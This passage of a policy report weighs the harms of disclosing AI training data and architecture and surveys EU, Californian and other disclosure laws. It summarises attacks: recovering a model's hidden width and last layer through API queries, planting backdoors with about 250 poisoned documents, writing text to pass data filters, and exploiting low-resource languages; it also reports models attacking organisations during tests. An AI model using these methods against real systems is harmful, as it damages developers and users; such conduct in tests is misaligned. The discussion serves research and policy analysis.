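Disclosure helps rivals only if it tells them something they don't already know, and some architectural facts are easier to find out than developers' silence suggests. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) worked out the width of several OpenAI models just by sending them queries. The width, or hidden dimension, is how many numbers the model passes to its last layer, which turns them into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores determine which token comes next.

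A tiny model might have a width of two and a vocabulary of five tokens. For each prompt, it calculates two internal numbers and derives all five scores from them. Once an observer has two lists of scores that are not multiples of each other, she can reproduce every later list by adding multiples of those two, so she concludes that the width is two.

The same reasoning works at full size. If W is the fixed table of weights in the last layer and *g* is the list of *h* internal numbers for one prompt, the scores are W × *g*. However many prompts the observer sends, at most *h* of the score lists she gets back can be independent. She therefore collects more lists than the likely width, *h*, and counts the independent ones. Because computers round their numbers, the contribution of each further direction won't fall to exactly zero, so she looks for a sharp drop. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with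 a width of 2,048, the method gave 2,047.

Commercial services did not show customers the full list of scores, but some showed probabilities for the top few tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues combined these features to reconstruct the rest. With OpenAI's permission, they tested five of its models available in January 2024. Finding the width cost about $1 for the ada model, $2 for babbage, and $200 and $800 for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Copying the whole last layer cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. They estimated that copying it would cost $2,000 and $8,000 for the two GPT-3.5 Turbo versions but did not attempt this.

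Those prices date from early 2024. After Carlini and colleagues reported the weakness, OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper does not specify which defences each company chose. One defence it proposes is refusing requests that use both features together, because having both made the attack ten times cheaper.

The leak was also small. Width alone does not reveal a model's size, and the researchers saw no obvious way to recover anything beyond the last layer and no immediate practical use for what they had found. OpenAI let them publish the widths of three models it had withdrawn, but asked them to withhold the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which it still sold.

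Training data can also leak, as researchers have shown by extracting passages from closed models, so Zingg and colleagues call it naive to assume that unpublished data will stay hidden. But these fragments do not reveal the proportions of the data mixture, the filtering rules or the tasks used in reinforcement learning, and a developer's claim to have real secrets is most believable for these details.

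### Attackers and poisoned data

OpenAI cited safety as well as competition when it withheld the details of GPT-4, and information about training can help an attacker. Zingg and colleagues give several examples. Safeguards often work less well in languages that were rare in the training data, so an attacker who can read that data can pick a promising language without trial and error. Someone who knows how a developer filters its data may be able to write text that passes the filter. There is also some evidence that attackers succeed more often when they have access to a model's guardrails.

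Advocates of openness answer by pointing to open-source software, where strangers read the code, find faults and report them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) argues that publication helps defenders if attackers probably have the knowledge already and if openness leads people to find and fix weaknesses. Software often meets both conditions. Armies, by contrast, do not publish maps of their minefields, because outsiders could tell them little about where to place the mines.

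Zingg and colleagues argue that language models fit the second condition badly. A programmer can usually repair software by changing a few lines, but nobody has a cheap and reliable way to remove a fault from a trained model. Fine-tuning may only hide the fault, and retraining is expensive. The people at risk may also have no control over the repair, because someone who gets instructions for a weapon from a faulty model will not install the corrected version.

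This seriously challenges the assumption that more openness always means more security, but it applies less to the disclosures that regulators and writers usually ask for. The most effective attacks in the review depend on having the weights, because anyone who has them can cheaply train the safeguards away. Zingg and colleagues ask future researchers to measure how much risk open data, open training code and open weights each add, which shows how little anyone knows about the risk from data alone. Attackers who can only send prompts already succeed often. The review also finds that openness has benefits. Outsiders can check open data for test questions and read open training code for malicious instructions, and much of what developers know about defending closed models came from research on open ones.

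Data poisoning seems to offer a direct reason for keeping training data secret. An attacker plants text where a developer is likely to collect it, hoping that the model will learn a hidden behaviour from it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data, which would be an enormous amount of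 text for a large model.

Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, describes these as simple backdoors for low-stakes behaviour. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The study does not show that an attacker could plant something more dangerous in a current frontier model, which is far larger and goes through much more training after pretraining.

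Souly and colleagues also did not test whether keeping the training data secret protects a model. Their result suggests that keeping its size secret does not, since an attacker needs roughly the same number of documents whatever the size. Everyone already knows that developers collect text from the public web, so a developer that admits to it gives an attacker no new information. But disclosing the filter's working rules, or the names of small sites that the developer copies often, would help an attacker place text and get it through the filter.

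Publishing the data would not help defenders much either. Zingg and colleagues conclude that open data do not meaningfully help people detect a poisoned model, because the collections are too large to inspect closely and an attacker can disguise the planted text. Some developers release a list of web addresses instead of the files, which creates an opening for attackers because whoever controls a page later can change what the next user downloads.

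A developer can therefore reasonably decline to publish its exact filter rules, but the same reason does not justify withholding the general description of its filtering that a safety assessor needs.

### People in the data and people who might sue

Training data can contain names, addresses, medical histories and private conversations. If a developer publishes the files, anyone can search them, and the developer cannot take them back. Zingg and colleagues note that software for removing personal details misses some of them. Mathematical methods that limit what a model can learn about any one person are costly and make the model's answers less useful. Worse still, the published index of LAION-5B contained links to images of abused children.

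Privacy is a very strong reason not to publish raw data, but it is almost no reason to withhold anything else. A description of the sources exposes nobody. A membership check tells a person whether her data was used in training, and the developer can give the answer to her alone. Without it, she could try outsiders' statistical tests, but these are generally weak on large models. Refusing to tell her shields the developer from a request to erase her data and does not protect her privacy.

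A related problem is that developers may not have the right to publish data that belong to someone else. A publisher may license its archive for training but forbid the developer to share copies. Nvidia released most of the data for its Nemotron 3 models but held back some that it had no right to redistribute. Requiring developers to publish every training file would discourage them from using licensed material, and Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that good proprietary data improve a model. Requiring developers only to name their licensors would not have this effect, unless the contracts also keep the names secret.

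The argument that disclosure invites lawsuits is awkward for developers to make openly. Published data give a copyright owner proof that a developer used her work, which she would otherwise have to find by other means. Zingg and colleagues report that legal uncertainty has already led developers to publish less of their data. Their explanation is plausible, and it means that a developer that discloses its data can attract lawsuits that a secretive competitor with the same data avoids.

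But that does not mean a legislator should count the lawsuit as a harm. If the developer broke the law, the copyright owner is entitled to sue, and secrecy only helps the developer avoid liability. If the developer did not break the law, it still has to pay lawyers, perhaps for years while courts decide what the law is, and its customers may worry about losing the model. These harms are real. They are a reason to clarify copyright law and apply the same disclosure requirements to all developers, so that honest ones do not suffer for disclosing first, but not a reason to let every developer stay silent. Perault complains in *AI Model Facts* that some proposals for copyright disclosure seem designed to influence pending cases. Their sponsors may have that motive, but a novelist's interest in knowing about her own book does not depend on whether a case is pending.

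### The cost to small firms

Perault writes for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, and he opposes most of the proposed mandates mainly on behalf of such companies. A large company can give the work to its legal department, but a start-up may have no lawyer, and it faces penalties, sometimes criminal ones, for mistakes. If every American state wrote its own rules, a start-up would have to follow fifty sets of them. Perault expects the market to end up with fewer and larger companies.

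The mechanism is sound, because much of the cost of a disclosure does not depend on the size of the firm. A hypothetical report costing $100,000 would take 10 per cent of the revenue of a firm that earns $1 million a year and 0.001 per cent for one that earns $10 billion. But Perault gives no actual figures for the cost of any disclosure, and experience so far does not suggest that the burden is impossible. Writer, a much smaller company than Google, scored 72 in the 2025 transparency index.

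Legislators can also write rules that spare small firms. Bommasani and colleagues recommend thresholds based on, for instance, training compute or number of users, and admit that any threshold is imperfect. Perault himself suggests that start-ups which fine-tune another company's model should not have to describe how that company trained it, since they do not know, and he is clearly right. The burden will also depend on when a firm starts keeping records. A firm can quickly note each dataset's source and licence when it acquires the data, but may be unable to reconstruct them two years later.

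Perault proposes an alternative, a short fact sheet listing the model's release date, knowledge cutoff and languages, the company's headquarters location, a link to the terms of service and perhaps some standard test scores. Any firm could produce it in an afternoon, but it would give the novelist, the privacy claimant and the safety assessor almost none of the information they want.

### Why firms stay silent when buyers distrust silence

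Even if disclosure has these drawbacks, a developer with clean data might be expected to publish, if only to distinguish itself from the others. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, writing separately in 1981, explained why nearly all firms should end up disclosing. Suppose that firms' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that firms may stay silent but cannot lie, and that buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If all firms stay silent, buyers expect 0.5, so every firm above 0.5 gains by disclosing. Buyers then conclude that the silent firms lie below 0.5 and offer them 0.25, so firms above 0.25 disclose as well. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by disclosing.

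In 1983 Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure, and the process then stops partway. Let the cost be *c*, and let *t* be the quality above which firms disclose. Buyers expect silent firms to have an average quality of *t*/2. A firm exactly at *t* receives *t* − *c* if it discloses and *t*/2 if it does not, and it must be indifferent between them:

*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*.

With a disclosure cost of *c* = 0.2, firms with a quality below 0.4 stay silent, and buyers pay them 0.2. Buyers underrate a firm with a quality of 0.35, but it would keep only 0.15 if it paid to disclose. A firm with a quality of 0.1 benefits from silence because buyers overrate it. Once the cost reaches 0.5, no firm discloses.

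For AI developers, the cost of disclosure, *c*, includes the advantage that rivals gain, the lawsuits and the legal fees. Buyers may be right to distrust a silent developer, but their distrust may not be enough to make it disclose. Its silence shows only that disclosure would cost it more than it would gain, not that it has something terrible to hide. Anything that lowers the cost will lead more firms to disclose. At *c* = 0.05, only those below 0.1 stay silent. Disclosing less detail can lower the cost, as can disclosing to a recipient who keeps the information confidential.

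The example also shows that any case for a mandate must rest on effects outside this simple market. With *c* = 0.2, 60 per cent of firms disclose voluntarily, at an average cost of 0.12 across all firms. Forcing everyone to disclose raises that average to 0.2. The average price stays at 0.5, because buyers were already paying the right amount on average, so the mandate moves money from worse firms to better ones and wastes an extra 0.08 per firm. Outside this simple market, buyers may choose differently once they know which firm is which, and people who buy nothing, such as the novelist, may need the information. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* makes a similarly broad argument that without enough disclosure the public cannot judge the social value of a system, so the people who run it lack the right incentives.

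*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) points out, however, that sellers in real markets can disclose selectively, delay bad news or bury it in complexity, and that developers can choose which facts go into a model card (a short document describing a model) and which test scores to advertise. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that when disclosure costs are uncertain, firms may systematically disclose unfavourable news, so an outsider cannot assume that only good firms disclose. Many chatbot buyers probably also care little about training data. If so, publishing it earns the developer nothing, so even a tiny cost is enough to deter disclosure.

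### Whether openness makes a race more dangerous

Another argument for secrecy is that it protects everyone's safety. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) expects the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good. But he warns that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the competition around the time someone builds advanced AI. The leading developer might then be unable to use any safety method that slows it down without losing the race.

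Suppose that a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and wants to spend four months on safety tests. Publishing a method that saves the rival three months would cut that lead to three months, which is too short to finish the tests and stay ahead. With a twelve-month lead, the developer could publish and still finish the tests in time, and with a two-month lead it could not finish them in time even if it published nothing. If *L* is the lead, *d* the delay for testing and *k* the time that the rival saves, publication changes the outcome only when *d* < *L* < *d* + *k*. This argument against disclosure therefore applies only within that limited range, and only if the leader would have used its lead for safety.

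Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a formal model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. In the model, danger rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It also rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows how far behind it is may see that reducing safety would put it ahead. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later studied technology races under greater uncertainty and found that the effect of information depends on the conditions of the race. The original model concerns information about capabilities, which developers publish freely in the test scores that accompany every release. They hide their training data, citing safety among their reasons.

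Economists have likewise found that firms in research races compete hardest when they are close together, according to *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016). But the paper also lists reasons a firm might choose to disclose, including to persuade cautious competitors to drop out, so news of a firm's success can discourage its rivals as well as spur them on.

The race argument also assumes that each side would rather win dangerously than lose. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) questions this for countries that might build superintelligent AI. In its model, a loss of control harms the winner and loser alike. Countries either pause or race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and if the shared harm is great enough, self-interest can lead them to prefer a moratorium. The conclusions of all these models depend on assumptions about the players. Nobody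 has measured how much a published training method shortened a rival's work or whether the leader then did less testing.

Secrecy also carries a danger. Krakovna (2016), discussing Bostrom's paper in *Clopen AI*, considers it justified to fear concentrating the power to create artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking). A developer that keeps a long lead may use it to run safety tests or to gain control over everyone else, and outsiders who know nothing about its work will find it hard to tell which.

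The race argument is a reason not to publish a new architecture or training method that would save a close rival months of work, but it is no reason to hide which books a developer copied or whether test questions were in the training data. Bostrom himself thinks openness about safety measures and goals is probably good in both the short and long run.

### Telling a sound claim of harm from a generic one

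Anyone who is told that disclosure would do harm, such as a regulator, judge or customer, can ask four questions about the particular item. Do the people who might misuse it already know it? Who would gain from it, and what could they do with it? Would a less detailed version serve the purpose of disclosure? How long would the harm last?

A developer that has released its weights can no longer claim that the number of layers is secret. The developer of a closed model should explain why a competent rival could not work out the detail it wants to keep secret, the way Carlini and colleagues worked out the width, or learn it from an open model that uses the same technique.

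A developer that claims disclosure would do harm should identify who would gain from it. "Competitors" is too vague when only a handful of companies could afford to use a frontier training recipe, though many more could afford to use a small model's. If a copyright owner with a valid claim would gain, the developer has described a loss to itself, not harm to the public.

A description of the dataset or a membership check is enough for most of the aims that Shen and colleagues examined, so an objection to releasing whole datasets doesn't justify withholding these more limited disclosures. Sometimes, though, no limited disclosure is safe. Hattingh imagines a new and efficient safety test that a competitor could copy as soon as it knew the basic idea. Even a one-sentence summary would reveal the secret, so the developer would have a strong case for keeping the idea from the public, though not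 necessarily from a regulator.

Commercial harm from disclosure usually fades, but harm to privacy may last for the rest of a person's life. The compute used to train frontier models grew by a factor of thousands in about two years, so a training recipe from the start of that period is now mainly of historical interest.

| Item | Do outsiders know it? | Who gains if the developer publishes it? | Would less detail do? | Does the harm fade? |
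|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width of a withdrawn model | They may be able to infer it | Hardly anyone | There is little left to trim | Yes, it mostly has |
| Share of test questions found in the training data | No | Customers; rivals learn almost nothing | The figure is already short | There is little harm to fade |
| Names of book collections | Sometimes | Copyright owners; rivals a little | Not for a novelist, unless she can get a membership check | Legal risk lasts for years |
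| Exact filter rules for a current model | Rarely | Rivals and people who plant text | Yes: subjects, amount removed, test results | Yes, once the developer replaces the filter |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks and scoring rules | Rarely | Rivals with enough compute | Yes, for most purposes: types of task and rough numbers | Probably, as methods change |
| Users' conversations | No | Rivals, fraudsters and the merely curious | Yes: whether the developer used them and how it removed personal details | Not for the people concerned |

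When a regulator asks a developer to publish how it filters its training data, the developer might reply that its data practices are proprietary and commercially sensitive. It could instead reply that the exact rules would let someone who plants text on the web write it to pass the filter, that it expects to replace the rules within a year, and that it will meanwhile publish the subjects it filters and the share of documents it removed. The regulator can check this second reply and hold the company to its date.

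## Legislation that requires disclosure

A developer can weigh the harms of disclosure against its benefits only where the law leaves it a choice. In each market, it must find out whether a statute covers its model, what it must disclose and to whom, how the recipient must protect secrets, and the penalty for not disclosing. The EU AI Act and California's AB 2013 are the two laws that matter most here, and neither requires the developer of a closed model to publish its architecture. Nearly everything they require developers to publish concerns training data. Under the EU law, developers disclose information about architecture privately to regulators and business customers, while AB 2013 does not require them to disclose it at all.

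### Which models the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. GPT-3, which took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations to train, would have qualified. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, and imposes further duties.

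A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may also become a provider (the Act's word for the company responsible for a model). Under the guidelines, this generally happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few start-ups use close to that much to modify a model.

Providers of general-purpose models released on or after 2 August 2025 have had to comply with their duties under the EU AI Act since that day, while those with older models generally have until 2 August 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU adopted the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

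### What regulators and business customers receive

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act lists four duties for model providers. A provider must keep technical documentation ready for national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must give information to companies that intend to build the model into their own products. It must have a policy for complying with copyright law, including a way to detect and respect publishers' opt-outs. It must also publish a summary of the content used for training.

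Annex XI requires the technical documentation to cover the model's architecture, number of parameters, design specifications and training methods, and the main design choices with the reasons for them. For the training data, the documentation must give the type, provenance and number of data points, and explain how the provider obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered the material and what it did to detect unsuitable sources and bias. It must also state the computing power and energy used in training. OpenAI, Google and xAI scored zero for basic model information in the 2025 transparency index, but each must have this documentation ready for the AI Office for any model it has released in the EU since August 2025.

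Providers have to hand over the documentation only on request, so the Office doesn't automatically have a file on every model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* also requires the contents only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so people can disagree about how much detail is required.

Providers of systemic-risk models must also document their evaluation strategies and results, and any adversarial testing they carried out. Where applicable, the annex, as reproduced by the German data protection consultancy DATUREX, also requires them to describe the system architecture, including how software components "build or feed into each other". For GPT-5, this description should include the router.

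The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out a shorter list for downstream companies. It includes the architecture, the number of parameters, the longest input the model accepts, the type and provenance of the training data, and how that data was curated. It leaves out the computing power and the reasons for design choices.

The law treats trade secrets differently depending on whether a provider is informing downstream companies or the AI Office. The duty to inform downstream companies applies "without prejudice" to the protection of trade secrets, but the next lines require the information to contain "at a minimum" everything in Annex XII. A provider that regards its parameter count as a trade secret and a customer that wants the number can therefore both cite the provision in their favor. The duty to inform the AI Office has no such reservation, so the provider must supply the required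 information even if it is a trade secret, and rely on the Office to keep it confidential.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, partly settles the conflict. Independent experts wrote it, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. The transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form that combines both annexes and marks who may see each entry. The AI Office can request the number of parameters to two significant figures, but downstream companies see only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. Developers describe the architecture in general terms, and the form gives "a transformer architecture" as an example. This is the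 lowest level on the disclosure scale set out earlier in this report. Only authorities can request the separate entries on design specifications and the training process.

Signing the Code is a convenient but optional way to show compliance. A provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. xAI, for instance, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must find its own way to document its models and copyright policy.

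If a provider releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, it does not have to provide technical documentation or information for downstream developers. This exemption makes sense for architecture, which is already public, but less sense for training data, which the weights do not reveal. The provider must still publish a training data summary and have a copyright policy. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

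### What the EU makes public

The training data summary is the only one of these documents that is public. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the summary should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, to exercise their rights. The provider must use the Commission's template, which covers the kinds and main sources of data and how the provider processed them. The template doesn't require information about how the model is built, except the name of any earlier model that the provider modified.

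A recital (an introductory passage that explains the law's purpose) says that the summary should be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed, to protect trade secrets. This compromise favours developers, because they don't have to disclose the proportions in which they mix their sources or the exact rules of their filters. The summary also won't be detailed enough to show whether a particular book is in the data.

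WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* reports that the Commission will not audit the training content itself, though it can act on complaints or on alerts from its scientific panel. Article 89 gives downstream companies a formal right to complain if a provider breaks any of its duties, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. A software company that never received the information in Annex XII can therefore file a formal complaint. A writer who thinks a provider's summary of its training data is false can write to the AI Office, but she has no such right under Article 89.

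Employees may be better placed than outsiders to expose false documentation, since outsiders never see it. The European Commission has opened a whistleblower tool for people who work with model providers, and promises in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* to keep what they send confidential.

### Requests, evaluations and fines

The AI Office normally starts with "technical compliance dialogues", which it calls its first choice of tool. The European Commission says it will use its formal powers where these dialogues are not enough.

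The Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. Under Article 91 it can demand the documentation that a provider already has to keep, plus any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91*. Lawyers may reply on the provider's behalf, but the provider is responsible for any mistakes. The phrase "any additional information" could cover a sample of the training data or a search of the files for a particular work, as long as the Commission can show that it needs one to assess compliance.

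If the answers are not sufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to ask for source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for permission to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and it can make the provider switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did. Casper and colleagues call this kind of access white-box. The regulation's list does not name training data, but it is not exhaustive.

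Several rules protect the sensitive material that providers hand over. Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code, request only information that is strictly necessary, keep it secure, and delete it once they no longer need it. Outside experts who carry out an evaluation must accept the same duty of confidentiality, and the Commission must check their security arrangements before it appoints them. It must also consider any contracts they had with AI providers in at least the previous twelve months. The provider being evaluated can object in writing to an expert it considers unsuitable.

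Secrets could also leak if the Commission starts proceedings to fine a company, because the company has a right to see the evidence and the Commission's file may contain documents from competitors or customers. The implementing regulation handles this much as a protective order would in an American court. The company itself receives the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with the secrets blacked out. A small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the unredacted file but may not pass on its contents. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them.

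The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that this limit also applies to a provider that ignores a request for information, answers it misleadingly or obstructs an evaluation. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for refusing to tell the AI Office a model's parameter count. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal.

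### The requests of August 2026

The Commission used these powers within a month of receiving them. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which is too late for the first requests because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported them on 26 August. Mätzler's date is probably more accurate, since his firm represents model providers before the Office.

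One set of requests concerned safety and security, outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. The other went to companies that had published no training data summary and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. These companies were told to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules and to supply detailed summaries of their data. Mondaq says more than 30 companies received this second set. However, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), which reports the Commission's confirmation of 1 September, gives "more than thirty" as the total contacted on both subjects.

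The difference affects how common non-disclosure appears to be. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the research group AIAL had found 39 published summaries by 7 August and thought that 20 more models should have had one. That count fits the lower reading better, though the Commission may know of providers that AIAL missed. On either reading, a substantial minority of providers had not met a duty that was already a year old.

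Mätzler reports that the letters carried the title "Simple request for information". A developer of a general-purpose model would be unwise to conclude from this title that it may decline to answer, because under Article 91 the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows fines for failing to do so. Companies may decline simple requests in other areas of EU law and, according to Mondaq, may also decline those the AI Office sends about certain AI systems.

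The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the Commission's requests for information as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. Arab48 reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, and that the requests did not establish any breach. The Commission did not at first identify the recipients, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later named OpenAI and Anthropic among them. Both companies' models had attacked other organisations during tests. As of 24 November, the requests were still the main enforcement news in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

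The episode suggests that safety incidents may draw public attention and legal pressure away from the missing summaries. It is too early to know whether the Commission will fine anyone for a poor summary or only for having none.

### AB 2013 and its twelve topics

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians, whether or not they charge for it, if the system or a substantial modification of it was released on or after 1 January 2022. It sets no threshold for computing power, revenue or number of users. The law therefore applies to models that the EU exempts until August 2027, and to small companies that the frontier-model laws do not cover.

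The developer must post a high-level summary of its datasets on its website before each release or substantial modification. The law lists twelve topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, for which a general range is enough
4. the types of data points
5. whether the data include anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
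6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned or otherwise modified the data, and why
10. when the data were collected, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether it used synthetic data

Six of the twelve topics begin with "whether", so a developer can answer much of the list in a few words. An answer about data sources could reveal far more, but the law requires only a summary and sets no level of precision. "Publicly available websites" and a list of the thousand most-used websites would both describe the sources. None of the topics concerns model architecture.

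AB 2013 exempts systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity or to operate aircraft, and systems for national security or defence that only federal bodies can use. It has no exception for trade secrets, and it doesn't direct developers to take them into account, as the EU's downstream rules do. A developer can protect its secrets only by keeping the summary general or by persuading a court to block the law, as xAI is attempting in *xAI v. Bonta*.

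AB 2013 counts a company as a developer if it substantially modifies a system, including by fine-tuning that materially changes how the system performs. Such a company can describe the examples it added but probably not the data used to train the original model. Perault wanted to spare start-ups in this position, but the law contains no express exception for them. The practical solution is for the company to describe its own data fully and link to the original developer's page for the rest.

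The law does not specify who enforces it or set a penalty. Lawyers expect the state to rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows the Attorney General and certain local prosecutors to sue over any unlawful business practice and seek up to $2,500 for each violation. The total penalty is trivial if a court treats a missing web page as one violation, but could be enormous if it counts a separate violation for each Californian user. Private plaintiffs can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law if they lost money or property because of the violation. A novelist, for example, would find it hard to show that she lost money because a web page was vague, rather than because her book was copied.

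### Frontier-model laws ask about risk

California's other important statute, SB 53, took effect on the same day as AB 2013 but has a different aim. It applies to developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that gives the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use, and summarizes the risk assessments and any outside evaluators' role in them. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They must report a critical safety incident to the same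 office within 15 days, or notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

SB 53 does not require companies to describe their training data or model architectures. A company might have to mention either one to explain its risk assessment, for example if the assessment relies on texts about pathogens having been filtered out. The statute lets the company redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. This is better than letting companies omit the information without saying so, because readers learn that something is missing and the state can later ask to see it. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

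New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows redactions for trade secrets, but it gives them 72 hours to report an incident. An office within the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers of frontier models should also check Illinois SB 315.

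These laws are of almost no use to someone looking for training data, although they are sometimes listed with AB 2013 as "AI transparency" statutes. They help safety assessors somewhat by revealing what the developer tested, but an assessor who works for the AI Office learns more from Annex XI documentation.

### Washington

State disclosure laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft federal legislation that would displace many of them. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Until Congress or a court removes a state law, a developer that ignores it risks penalties.

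Members of Congress have also proposed requiring developers to disclose information about their training data. The Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, which Adam Schiff introduced in 2024, would have required developers to send the Register of Copyrights a detailed summary of the copyrighted works in their data at least 30 days before releasing an AI system. Under Senator Peter Welch's TRAIN Act, a copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had used her work could obtain a subpoena for records that would identify the work. If the developer failed to comply, a court could presume that it had copied the work.

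Of the measures described here, the TRAIN Act comes closest to the membership check that Shen and colleagues found in none of the policies they examined. It would let the novelist find out whether her own book was in the training data without exposing the rest of the developer's data. But she can't use it unless Congress enacts the bill.

### China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies to give information about both training data and model architecture to regulators, but not to the public. The measures apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. When regulators inspect a service, Article 19 requires the provider to explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its labelling rules and the mechanisms of its algorithm, and to give technical help. Officials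 and others involved in the inspection must keep trade secrets confidential. A provider that refuses to correct a violation can lose permission to operate the service.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires operators of "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care and hiring, to have a plan for explaining the system's results, including an overview of the training data, as far as technically feasible.

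The United Kingdom has no comparable statute for training data or architecture, but data protection law applies. TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026) reports that ten developers, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, made or promised improvements after the British data protection regulator, which had criticised vague statements about personal data, scrutinised them.

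### A model released in October 2026

Suppose that a Canadian company with a turnover of €2 billion releases a chatbot on 15 October 2026 in both the EU and California. The underlying model is a new one with 400 billion parameters, all of which it uses for every token, and the company trained it on 20 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training took

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

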